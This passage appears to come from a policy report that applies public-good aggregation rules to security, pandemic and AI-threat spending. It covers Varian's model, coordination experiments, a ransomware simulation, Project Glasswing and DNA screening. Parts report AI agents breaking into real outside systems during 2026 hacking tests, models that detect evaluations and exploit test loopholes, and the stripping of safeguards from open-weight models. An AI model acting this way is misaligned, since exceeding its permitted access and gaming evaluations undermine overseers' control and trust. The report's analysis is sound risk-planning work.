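So far, we have assumed that a single planner controls the whole budget. In practice, banks, hospitals, AI companies and governments each decide how much to spend on protection. Each compares the cost with its own benefit and ignores what everyone else would gain. The amount of protection lost as a result and the remedy both depend on the aggregation rule.

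### A system that two parties share

Varian models two parties whose efforts x₁ and x₂ keep a shared system running. The aggregation rule F turns the two efforts into one level, and the system works with probability P(F), which rises with F at a diminishing rate. Party i gains vᵢ if the system works and pays cᵢ for each unit of its own effort, so its expected payoff is

P(F(x₁, x₂))vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

Suppose a bank and a small software firm run a payment system that works with probability 1 − e^(−F). The bank gains $20 million if it works and pays $2 million per unit of effort. The firm gains $4 million and pays $1 million per unit. With this formula, a party acting alone stops adding effort when the chance of failure has fallen to its cost per unit divided by its benefit. The bank stops at 10%, after 2.3 units of effort, and the firm stops at 25%, after 1.39 units.

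Under summation, the bank supplies its 2.3 units and the firm supplies nothing, because the system is already safer than the firm would pay to make it. A planner would count both parties' benefits and use the firm's cheaper effort. The firm would then supply 3.2 units, and the chance of failure would fall to 4.2%. This would cost $3.2 million, whereas the bank spends $4.6 million on a less reliable system.

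Under the weakest-link rule, neither party gains by doing more than the other, so each matches the other's effort up to the amount it would have chosen alone. Any equal pair of efforts from zero to 1.39 is therefore an equilibrium, where neither party could do better by changing only its own effort. The firm sets the upper limit because its ratio of benefit to cost is lower. A planner would have both supply 2.08 units.

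Under best-shot, only one party acts. Varian takes this to be the party with the higher ratio, as under summation, but the example has a second equilibrium in which the firm acts. Once the firm has supplied 1.39 units, the bank can't add to them, so it would have to spend $4.6 million on a complete effort of its own to cut the chance of failure from 25% to 10%. That reduction is worth only $3 million to the bank.

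| Rule | Who acts without a planner | Chance of failure | Chance of failure with a planner | Combined loss from having no planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | Bank | 10% | 4.2% | $2.8 million |
| Weakest-link | Both, equally | 25% at best, 100% at worst | 12.5% | $0.9 million at best, $14.8 million at worst |
| Best-shot | Bank or firm | 10% or 25% | 4.2% | $2.8 million or $3.2 million |

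*The combined loss is the fall in the two parties' expected benefits minus their costs.*

The results in the table match Hirshleifer's prediction that under-provision is mildest under weakest-link and worst under best-shot, provided the weakest-link parties reach their best equilibrium. Summation does almost as badly as best-shot here because only one party contributes under either rule. Varian attributes this extreme free riding to the form of the payoffs, in which a party's willingness to pay doesn't depend on its income.

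Hirshleifer expected the best equilibrium because parties may act one after another. If the bank goes first under weakest-link, it knows that the firm will match it up to 1.39 units, so it supplies 1.39. Under summation, going first can do harm, because the bank can commit to supplying nothing. The firm then supplies its 1.39 units, and the chance of failure rises from 10% to 25%. The bank still does better, with $15 million instead of $13.4 million. For summation, Varian advises making the party with the lower ratio move first.

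### Adding more parties

Now suppose that every party gains $10 million from a working system and pays $1 million per unit of effort. Under summation, the parties together reduce the chance of failure only to 10%, however many of them there are. A planner would reduce it to 5% with two parties and 1% with ten, because each additional party benefits from the same effort, so the shortfall in protection grows with the number of parties.

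Under weakest-link, there is no shortfall in the best equilibrium. Each additional party adds one more benefit but also one more link to maintain, so the planner would also stop at 10%, regardless of the number of parties. This is the strongest case for Hirshleifer's optimism, but it depends on the parties being identical.

If one of ten parties pays $5 million per unit while the rest still pay $1 million, that party will stop at a 50% chance of failure, and so will the other nine. A planner would use the average cost, $1.4 million, and reduce the chance of failure to 14%. Varian concludes that when costs differ, adding parties makes a system more reliable under summation, where the party with the lowest costs sets the level, and less reliable under weakest-link, where the party with the highest costs does. A large and varied group, such as all the world's governments, is therefore the hardest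 case for the weakest-link rule.

### Whether people find the good equilibrium

In theory, weakest-link groups can end up anywhere between no protection and the best equilibrium, so experimenters have tested what happens in practice. Harrison and Hirshleifer found the strongest support for the theory when players moved in turn. When players chose at the same time, without seeing each other's choices, they made only partial progress towards the ideal.

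Those weakest-link games had two players. In 1990 John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published a version with 14 to 16. Each player chose a whole number from 1 to 7, representing effort, and earned

$0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − $0.10 × (own number)

If everybody chose an effort level of 7, each earned $1.30, and if everybody chose 1, each earned $0.70. Someone who chose 7 while another player chose 1 earned only $0.10. The players repeated the game ten times, and after each round they learned only what they had earned. Devetag and Ortmann (2006) recount in *When and Why?* that the groups quickly fell to the lowest effort. When the experimenters stopped charging for effort above the minimum, players soon chose high numbers. In some sessions the experimenters brought the charge back, and the groups fell again despite their recent success.

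Pairs who played together repeatedly did reach the best outcome, but pairs who met a new partner each time did not. The payoffs suggest why group size matters so much. For a player who expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 instead of 1 gains $0.60 if all the others choose 7 and loses $0.60 otherwise, so it pays on average only if the others are more likely than not to all choose 7. That requires more than 50% confidence in a single partner, but more than 95% confidence in each of 15 others who choose independently. A player who thought each of the 15 was 90% likely to choose 7 would expect all of them to do so only 21% of the time.

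Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt (2013), in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, report that effort usually falls towards the minimum in groups of more than about three players. They tested whether groups of four would do better if one player chose publicly before the rest. Some groups did well, but effort stayed low in most, and it made no difference whether the leader had volunteered or been picked at random. They attribute the low effort mainly to the leaders rather than the followers.

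Devetag and Ortmann are more hopeful. They argue that the famous early results came from unfavourable designs, and that coordination failure is likely to be the exception both in the laboratory and outside it. Groups do better when the best outcome pays more, when effort costs less, or when they have more rounds to explore. But none of these helps much against a catastrophe that leaves no later rounds, and effort is often expensive for the parties with the weakest defences.

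Uncertainty about how much protection is enough makes matters worse. Economists in Vienna gave students 20 tokens each and put them in groups of ten. If a group missed a threshold, every member lost €15. Under the weakest-link rule, every member had to contribute at least the threshold amount. Under the summation rule, the group's total had to reach ten times that amount. The students exchanged non-binding pledges before choosing how much to contribute.

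| Threshold per person | Chance of success under weakest-link | Chance of success under summation |
|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 90% | 60% |
| 14 to 16, exact number unknown | 46% | 74% |
| 10 to 20, exact number unknown | 15% | 50% |

When the threshold was known, the weakest-link groups did better, as Hirshleifer would have predicted. A threshold that everyone must reach is an obvious amount to settle on, and 99% of those students contributed at least 15 tokens. When the threshold was most uncertain, the average contribution hardly changed, but 5% of students gave nothing. If groups of ten are formed at random, about 40% will include at least one such student (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and under the weakest-link rule the other nine can't make up for the missing contribution.

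Pledges made a large difference. In an earlier round without them, only 30% of groups reached the known threshold under either rule, and the chance of success under weakest-link was 2% when the threshold was most uncertain. Most students kept their pledges. In earlier experiments where people broke theirs, uncertainty about the threshold had ruined cooperation under summation too.

The experiments are therefore more consistent than they first seem. Weakest-link groups do well when they are small or can talk, and when they know what level to aim for. Protection against a new AI-enabled threat is likely to involve many parties and an unknown threshold, so communication is the one favourable condition governments could readily provide.

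### A simulated ransomware economy

None of these games includes an attacker who profits from weak defences. Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025), in *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, simulated 5,000 organisations, 50 ransomware gangs and 200 insurers. In each round, every gang drew 100 targets at random and attacked if it expected a profit and could afford the attempt. Each organisation spent on security, bought insurance or did neither, whichever minimised its expected loss that round. An organisation that spent 1% of its wealth on security, roughly the real-world average, stopped 28% of attacks.

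When the organisations could choose freely, they lost everything in all 100 runs. Most of them did nothing at first, because the risk in any one round didn't justify the cost. The gangs collected about $17 trillion in ransoms after spending about $300 billion.

With a compulsory minimum for security spending of 1% per round, the organisations still lost all their wealth over about 700 rounds, although most of it now went on security. A minimum of 2% ended the attacks. Within about ten rounds, the average organisation could stop more than 70% of attacks, and the gangs weren't yet rich enough to afford to attack such well-protected targets. The organisations kept a sizeable part of their wealth and spent less on security in total than with the 1% minimum. Higher minimums also stopped the attacks but wasted money, and compulsory insurance changed very little.

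Hastings and Sethumadhavan conclude that security is a weakest-link game, though they did not build that into their model. The gangs rob weak organisations first and use the proceeds to attack strong ones. This isn't strictly the minimum rule, because the danger depends on how much the gangs can take from all the weak organisations together. One careless organisation among 5,000 would therefore do little harm to the rest.

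The organisations that choose freely also plan only one round ahead, so the 2% minimum may correct their short-sightedness as well as their failure to coordinate. The model leaves out attacks that spread from one organisation to another, and wealth never grows in the main runs. When Hastings and Sethumadhavan let it grow by 1% or more per round, the organisations outgrew their losses with almost no security. Most of the model's inputs are annual figures, so 1% is modest growth for a company. Hastings and Sethumadhavan accept that real organisations don't lose everything, and they put more weight on how outcomes respond to a policy than on the amounts. The simulation is good evidence that a minimum standard can deprive attackers of funds, but it doesn't justify setting the legal minimum at 2%.

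### Remedies under each rule

Under summation, the remedy is to share the cost of the cheapest supplier's effort. In the payment example, the firm would lose $2.9 million by supplying the planner's 3.2 units itself, and the bank would gain $5.8 million. Any payment from the bank to the firm between those amounts, conditional on the firm doing the work, leaves both better off.

Varian instead proposes fining the firm an amount equal to the bank's loss if the system fails. The firm then has $24 million at stake and chooses the planner's level without being told what it is. The fine works only if the firm can pay it, so it is a poor remedy for catastrophes that would cost more than any company owns.

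Strict liability makes a party pay for the other's losses however careful it was. It fails under the weakest-link rule because a party that expects full compensation has no reason to maintain its own link. Varian instead recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a minimum standard of care, here 2.08 units, and a party pays for the other's losses only if it falls short. The standard also gives everybody a number to settle on, which the Vienna groups needed.

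The standard leaves the firm about $0.2 million worse off than in the best voluntary equilibrium and the bank $1.1 million better off, so the bank may have to help. The form of the help matters:

- Cash has no effect in this model, because the firm's willingness to pay for protection doesn't depend on its income.
- If the bank does 0.69 units of the firm's work, the firm does 0.69 units less, since it is still content with a 25% chance of failure. The gift improves reliability only once it exceeds the 1.39 units that the firm would have supplied anyway.
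- If the bank pays half of the firm's costs, the firm doubles its ratio of benefit to cost and chooses 2.08 units, exactly the planner's level. The subsidy costs the bank $1.04 million, slightly less than its gain.

Cash is more useful when the weak party wants protection but can't afford it, as may be true of a poor country. Aid in kind lets the donor know what its money buys, but it can still replace protection the recipient would have provided itself. Tying help to the recipient's own effort avoids that problem, but doesn't help a party that can't afford even its share.

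Under the best-shot rule, the parties have to agree on who acts and give that party enough funding to reflect the benefit to everyone. A pooled fund can do both. If success is uncertain, the fund can back several projects.

### COVID-19 as a worked case

Sandler's *COVID-19 Activities* (2023) sorts pandemic measures by aggregation rule. Quarantines, vaccination, outbreak tracking and border checks are weakest-link. Testing, spare hospital capacity and shared stockpiles of protective equipment are summation. Identifying the virus and developing vaccines and drugs are best-shot or better-shot. Lockdowns have a threshold, because a lockdown that is too short or leaves out too many people doesn't slow the spread enough.

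Sandler then models the rules as small games between countries. In the basic weakest-link game, two countries each decide whether to run a quarantine that costs 5. If both do, each gets a benefit of 7 before subtracting that cost, but a single quarantine achieves nothing. A country should therefore quarantine if it is at least 5/7, or about 71%, sure that the other will. Neither can free-ride, and if one country quarantines first, the other does best to follow.

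That changes if some countries can't pay. Suppose two rich countries could cover the costs of four poor ones, which Sandler calls "shoring up" the weakest link. A rich country that did this alone would pay 25, including 5 for its own quarantine, and gain 7. The other rich country would pay only 5 for the same gain. The weakest-link rule had removed free riding, but it returns among the donors, so neither helps.

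More donors don't solve the problem. If ten rich countries shared the cost of four poor ones, each would pay 7 in total, but a country that left the others to help would still pay only 5. A country will help on its own if it has enough at stake. If one of the two rich countries gained 28 instead of 7, it would pay the whole 25 and come out 3 ahead. Sandler suggests that such large benefits can explain why capable countries acted against smallpox and polio. Otherwise, an international body such as the World Health Organization has to organise the donors.

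Vaccination fits the weakest-link rule less neatly than quarantine. Sandler argues that new variants come disproportionately from countries with low vaccination rates. But the number of infections also depends on a country's population, which a pure weakest-link rule ignores. A donor who wanted to prevent variants might do more good in a large country with moderate coverage than in a tiny one with almost none.

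For vaccine development, Sandler describes a game in which one unit of effort gives every country a benefit of 7 and two units from the same country give every country 13, at a cost of 5 per unit to the supplier. In equilibrium, one country supplies two units and nets 3, while the other supplies none and gets 13. If both countries supply two units, each nets only 3. Sandler sees such duplication in the separate vaccine programmes of the United States, China and Russia, though the less effective vaccines still had uses, such as where cold storage was hard to provide. Concentrating money on the country most likely to succeed would speed up discovery, but that country is usually already rich, so giving it money is unpopular.

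The opposite danger is that nobody acts. In another of Sandler's games, any country can identify a new virus at a cost of 10. Every country gains 15 if at least one does so and loses 20 if none does. Each would act if it were sure the others wouldn't, but would rather leave it to them. If they all choose at random, with the odds that make acting and waiting equally good, the chance that nobody acts is 8% with two countries and 22% with six. Naming a lead provider in advance removes this risk at almost no cost.

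### AI safety as a global public good

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment and several other institutions have applied the language of public goods to AI. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, covers all three rules, but only in one short list. Its example of summation, which it calls "aggregate efforts", is the joint development of standards for assessing safety. Its weakest-link example is basic safety and monitoring capacity in every country that develops or uses AI, and its best-shot example is technical breakthroughs that everyone could adopt.

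They don't work out how each rule affects incentives, and they don't return to the distinction in their closing research agenda. They do ask there which minimum safety requirements every country must guarantee and how to fund safety research despite free riding. The first is a weakest-link problem and the second is a summation or best-shot problem, and they call for different institutions.

Blomquist and colleagues warn that AI developers may move to countries with laxer rules. If they can, one lax country undermines every other country's standards, which makes enforcement a weakest-link problem. Countries' contributions to writing the standards may add up, as under a summation rule, but enforcement in that case requires every country that could host a developer to take part, and some of those countries may need help.

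Blomquist and colleagues mostly describe the incentive problem as free riding, or as a prisoner's dilemma in which each state would rather spend on its own advantage whatever its rivals do. That description fits the summation and best-shot rules. Under the weakest-link rule, a state may be willing to contribute if it trusts the others to do the same, so verification could secure contributions that subsidies alone would not.

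They also suggest that a powerful state might supply AI safety out of self-interest, whether or not anyone else contributes. It can fund research alone, but the world benefits only if it shares the results. Blomquist and colleagues point out that it may not want to share them, because some safety research also makes AI systems more capable. Under the weakest-link rule, the state's own spending is not enough even if it shares everything. It also has to persuade, help or compel every other party whose failure would be dangerous.

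## Which rule fits which AI-enabled threat

The case for levelling protection starts from the premise that one breach in any domain is enough for catastrophe. Whether that is true depends on how much harm counts as a catastrophe.

Suppose the threshold is ten million deaths. One release of an engineered virus could kill that many, because each infected person can infect others. A cyberattack would probably have to cut off power, water or food across a large region for weeks, with every attempt at repair failing. Mass persuasion probably could not do it in one breach, because it works on many people over months or years. At this threshold, the premise that one breach is enough is plausible for biology, doubtful for cyber and probably false for persuasion.

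Lowering the bar to, say, a thousand deaths would include more domains, since an attack that shut down a country's hospitals might kill that many people. But a second disaster of that size would add to the death toll of the first, so the any-breach structure no longer fits and the planner should minimise total expected harm. The lower bar therefore makes the premise true of more threats but weakens its support for levelling.

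AI systems acting outside human control fit awkwardly as a fourth domain, because the category is defined by who acts rather than how the harm happens. Such a system would probably cause a catastrophe by breaking into computers, helping to make a disease or manipulating people. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes loss of control as a malfunction, and cyberattacks, biological weapons and manipulation as malicious uses. A planner who lists all four as separate threats may count some catastrophes twice.

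The AI-related break-ins of 2026 were far below either bar. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents took part. Anthropic, Meta and Google also reported that models under test had entered real outside systems. Each of these was a breach in the security engineer's sense, but none was a failure large enough to cause the catastrophe. They are good evidence that containment, an early layer of defence, can fail at several companies, but much weaker evidence about whether the later layers would hold.

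Whole domains are therefore too coarse to classify. Each contains several defensive tasks, and the efforts behind them combine in different ways.

### Finding software flaws and fixing them

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. Anthropic also uses its models to search for such flaws in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain.

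Finding a particular flaw follows the best-shot rule, since one good report is enough for the maintainer to fix it. VulnCheck, a security firm, counted 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) reports that 1,654 of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger were duplicates. But different searchers also find different flaws, so their efforts partly add up across a large program.

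A flaw is harmless only after someone has checked the report, written a fix and installed it. Anthropic (2026) publishes counts for most of these stages in open-source software:

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| AI models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers replied | 3,635 |
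| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

*Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, so some of them may be false alarms.*

A series of stages like this follows the weakest-link rule, because the slowest stage limits how fast fixes come out. Finding twice as many possible flaws would barely help users while tens of thousands are waiting for review. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, already identified checking and repair as the limit. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down to give them more time to write fixes.

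More reports can even slow repair. Poireault reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports through Glasswing and had analysed 34 of them by early November. Nineteen weren't security flaws, and six were real but minor.

Repair is far behind search, but how far is in dispute. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck found only 217 findings marked as fixed in the ledger, 15 more than in September. Anthropic's count of fixes is higher and rose faster, from 421 in VulnCheck's September analysis to 629 in November. In about the same period, the number of possible flaws grew by almost 12,000, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Glasswing*, far more than either count of fixes.

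Cornelißen also notes that the public figures leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Those partners may be doing much better. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using another Anthropic tool fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were working on their own code, according to Anthropic. The bottleneck is worst where volunteers must do the repairs.

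A planner should therefore put the next dollar into reviewing and repairing open-source software. Some organisations already fund this work. Lightwell, a project at the IBM-owned software company Red Hat, had fixed 400 open-source flaws by October, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) argues that individual fixes are only a beginning and that shared software needs sustained investment.

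The number of flaws left in a program also matters, because an attacker may need only one. If a program has ten dangerous flaws and an attacker has an independent 1% chance of finding each, the chance of finding at least one is 9.6%. Fixing five flaws roughly halves that to 4.9%. If AI raises the attacker's chance to 20% per flaw, the overall chance is 89%. Fixing five flaws then lowers it only to 67%, and fixing the other five removes the rest. As attackers get better at searching, fixing only some of a program's flaws helps less, so it may be better to clean up one important program thoroughly than to fix a few flaws in each of many.

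### Installing the fixes

A software fix protects a computer only once it is installed. Across separate households and businesses, the rule is close to summation, since each updated computer protects its own users. Inside a hospital or a power company, the rule is closer to weakest-link, since one computer without the fix may give an intruder a way to reach the rest.

Slow installation of security patches is a serious problem. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that most cyberattacks use known flaws that companies haven't fixed on their own systems. Companies took a median of 43 days to deal with critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 the year before, according to Verizon figures in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026).

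AI makes the delay more dangerous, because a published fix reveals that a flaw exists. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of research summaries, describes an October 2026 test in which a freely downloadable model turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. Releasing a fix protects the people who install it quickly but may briefly increase the danger to everyone else.

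For ordinary users, the planner should look for whatever updates the most computers per dollar, such as automatic updates from the vendor. Critical networks need a minimum standard that covers every machine and defences that work before a fix arrives, such as a second login check. Anthropic recommends this check partly because it doesn't depend on any one fix.

### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make synthetic DNA can check their customers and compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences. If a customer knows which suppliers don't check, the weakest-link rule applies, because that customer can order from one of them however carefully the others screen. Raising coverage from 80% to 99% of suppliers would then add no protection against that customer until the rest also screened.

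The summation rule fits when a bad actor doesn't know which suppliers screen. If they pick a supplier at random, each additional supplier that screens lowers their chance of success by the same amount. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity nonprofit, include both coverage and uncertainty in their goals for 2030. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. Without that uncertainty, a bad actor could order from a supplier that doesn't screen, and 80% coverage would offer little protection.

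Screening also has to catch dangerous orders. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those recognised a dangerous order, a buyer who chose a supplier at random would fail 72% of the time. A buyer who could keep trying without consequences would still succeed eventually, so it is important that suppliers report the orders they refuse.

The United States took a step towards both coverage and reporting on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the new rules, which come fully into force in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that a federal agency has tested, and keep records for at least eight years. Screeners must report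 flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The rules still don't cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, or suppliers that serve only them. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, notes that such suppliers have little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress would cover every supplier. Certification may make uncertified suppliers easier to identify, although some of them may screen anyway.

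Under the weakest-link rule, even a small gap in screening matters if a determined customer can find a supplier that doesn't screen. The remaining gaps look small as a share of orders, since major American suppliers already support a law covering the whole market. The Scientist's *It's not safe to leave biosecurity to the honor system* raises the same concern about gaps between state laws, which would be easy to get around. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* reports on a June 2026 letter, supported by the heads of major AI companies, that called for a national requirement.

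A national law would still leave foreign suppliers uncovered. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. That incentive probably wouldn't influence suppliers that have no American customers.

DNA suppliers are also only one checkpoint among several. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worries that the policy leaves other routes open and doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use (quoted from a report in *Science* by 王, 2026, in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Monrad and colleagues are starting work on contract laboratories and suppliers of biological materials, but as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines. If someone blocked at one checkpoint could turn to another,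 the planner should strengthen whichever is easiest to pass, which may well be a neglected one.

A complete failure of screening would not by itself cause a catastrophe. The customer would still have to succeed in the laboratory, and public health agencies would have a chance to contain the outbreak. So although screening follows a weakest-link rule across suppliers, it is one of several layers of protection that back each other up. Gronvall considers it necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, which would also help against natural pandemics. Monrad and colleagues say that technical advances have made current screening insufficient on its own, and that screening might one day become a lower priority.

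### Medicines, clean air and masks

Research on vaccines and drugs is mostly better-shot, so a planner should fund several projects that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's potential to expand biosecurity solutions deserves at least as much attention as its threat to biosecurity. If AI speeds up the search for candidates, trials and manufacturing may become the slow stages, as repair is in Glasswing. The planner should then move money from search to those stages, just as a software planner should move it to repair.

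The benefits of filtering the air in buildings add up differently. Each filtered building protects the people in it and anyone they would otherwise have infected. The total benefit can therefore have a threshold. If each infected person would infect 1.2 others, filters that prevent a fifth of all infections lower that number to 0.96, and the outbreak dies out. If each person would infect three others, the same filters lower the number to 2.4, and the outbreak only slows down.

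A planner should start with the buildings where a dollar prevents the most infections, and should be more willing to spend a large sum if it might bring the average number of people each case infects below one. Filters can also work against many airborne diseases, even when no one knows which to expect, so they offer broad protection against biological threats.

Masks and other protective equipment follow the same pattern for the general public, but not for essential services. Power stations need water, water treatment needs electricity, and hospitals need both, so fully protecting the staff of one service does little good if another has to close. The planner should first protect the workers each service needs to keep running, then distribute the remaining equipment wherever it prevents the most infections. These classifications follow from how infections spread and how services depend on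 each other. There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026 about how such defences would perform against an AI-enabled outbreak.

### Safeguards on AI models

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and monitor how customers use them. Someone looking for help with an attack can choose among models, so the weakest-link rule applies, but only to models that are capable enough to help. If sⱼ is the strength of the safeguards on model j, the protection against misuse that requires a capability of at least k is

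G(k) = the smallest sⱼ among models with capability k or more

An old, weak model without safeguards doesn't lower G for an attack that it couldn't assist. A single capable one does.

Open-weight models are the main difficulty. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone can download and run the models. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can also remove their safeguards. Some models have few safeguards to begin with. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave the Chinese model GLM-5.2 risky cyber and biology tasks, and it refused none. G is close to zero for every capability these models have reached, however careful the closed developers are.

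Safeguards on closed models still protect against whatever only those models can do, until open-weight models catch up. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute had measured a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda by more than 100 contributors, cites estimates ranging from three to twelve months across all capabilities. People limited to a home computer wait longer, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on one matched the best models within a year.

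Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that this progress undercuts the case for restricting closed models. That is true of a restriction meant to be permanent. A restriction that gives defenders six months can still be valuable if they use the time, since six months is several times longer than the median company takes to deal with a critical flaw. But the extra time helps little if nobody has written the fix. By early November, Glasswing had been running for about as long as the lag Epoch AI estimated, and most of the open-source flaws Glasswing had reported were still unfixed.

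The planner should therefore hold the most capable closed models to a similar standard, because people who want to misuse one will prefer the least guarded. Once the models meet that standard, spending more on refusals at one company achieves little. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues favour filtering dangerous material out of the training data, the safeguard currently hardest to remove from a published model. They also made societal resilience a separate research priority in 2026, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

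### Resistance to mass persuasion

Harm from persuasion mostly adds up from person to person. Suppose a campaign reaches ten million people and misleads 0.5% of them, or 50,000. A warning system that completely protected half of the audience would prevent 25,000 of those cases, and extending it to the other half would prevent the rest. The planner should protect as many people as possible per dollar, giving priority to those who are easiest to mislead or whose decisions affect many others.

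A vote can introduce a threshold. If the campaign had to mislead 30,000 people to change the result, protecting half the audience would be enough to prevent that, and protecting the rest would not affect who won. Spending on protection would then do the most good in close contests. The people misled would still be harmed in other ways, so the threshold rarely replaces the summation rule altogether.

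The weakest-link rule partly applies to propaganda campaigns, because campaigners can move to whichever website has the weakest controls. But they gain only if their audience is there too, and most readers won't follow propaganda to an unfamiliar site. Exposing a campaign is closer to best-shot, because one researcher or company that identifies it can warn all the others.

The evidence on persuasion is weaker than the evidence on cyber. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments. Experiments can measure how a message affects people who agreed to read it, but a real campaign must first get people's attention and compete with everything else they read. Treating persuasion as summation is therefore reasonable for now, but without much confidence about how large the sum is.

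### AI systems outside human control

If accidents at different AI companies are independent, their risks roughly add up, as with other independent threats, and the planner should compare how much risk each dollar removes. The weakest-link rule doesn't fit these accidents, even though one company's dangerous system could harm everyone, because nobody chooses which company's system will go wrong.

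The rule changes when an attacker chooses the target. A thief who wants a powerful model will try the company with the worst security, so protection against theft is weakest-link among companies whose models are worth stealing. Companies can also affect each other's safety through competition. If a careless company gains customers by skipping tests, others may skip them too, and improving the careless company would then reduce the risk from several companies at once.

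The break-ins of 2026 involved systems from at least four companies, so the problem extends beyond one careless developer. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. If so, adopting those methods is more urgent than discovering new ones, which supports setting minimum standards. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe most such measures as voluntary.

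Research that discovers better methods follows a best-shot or better-shot rule, provided the discoverer shares the result. Every developer still has to adopt the methods separately. Within one company, the methods act as layers of protection, some of which may fail together. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues warn that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so people may struggle to check the oversight.

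### Whether attackers switch between domains

The weakest-link rule applies across domains only if an attacker can move between them, and most of the evidence concerns movement within one domain. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that unpatched software overtook stolen passwords as the main way into company networks, the first such change in almost 20 years of Verizon's annual survey. Verizon's researchers attribute the change more to slow patching than to AI. Attackers apparently adapted by taking the easier route, but they stayed within the cyber domain.

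In biology, the concern that customers who fail at one checkpoint will try another is mainly a sensible precaution and doesn't rest on recorded cases. There is even less evidence of criminals or terrorists moving between cyber and biology with AI's help.

AI probably makes switching easier, because one model can offer expertise in several fields. A hacker who would once have needed a biologist as an accomplice may now have less need for one. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models in both cyber and biology. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

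Even with expertise, a biological attack still requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and the attacker must want the result. A ransomware gang makes money by unlocking its victims' files, so better cyber defences are unlikely to turn it towards pandemics. A group that wants to kill as many people as possible might consider either a cyber or a biological attack. Levelling protection across the two domains makes sense against this second kind of attacker, who is probably much rarer. AI companies could help measure how often attackers switch by checking whether users blocked in one domain later ask for help in another.

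A highly capable AI system acting outside human control might switch between domains more easily than any human group, because it could have skills in the other three domains and no preferred method. Protection against such a system would follow the weakest-link rule across domains, even if few human attackers ever switched. The systems in the 2026 break-ins pursued computer targets during computer-security tests, so they provide no evidence of switching between domains.

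Domains can also fail together without anybody switching between them. The *International AI Safety Report* covers cyberattacks, biological risks, manipulation and loss of control in separate sections, but it describes a weakness that could affect them all. Bengio, Clare and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. Companies use such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a misleading test could leave several domains less protected than planners believe. Better testing would be a broad layer of protection, and planners should count its benefit in every domain.

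### Tasks, rules and allocations

| Task | What combines | Rule | Evidence | Implied allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | Searchers | Best-shot for one flaw, partly summation across many | Duplicate reports, and 18 flaws fixed before Anthropic reported them (VulnCheck) | Only as much search as reviewers can handle |
| Producing fixes | Stages from search to repair | Weakest-link | 37,966 possible flaws, 629 fixes (Anthropic) | Review and repair, especially for volunteer projects |
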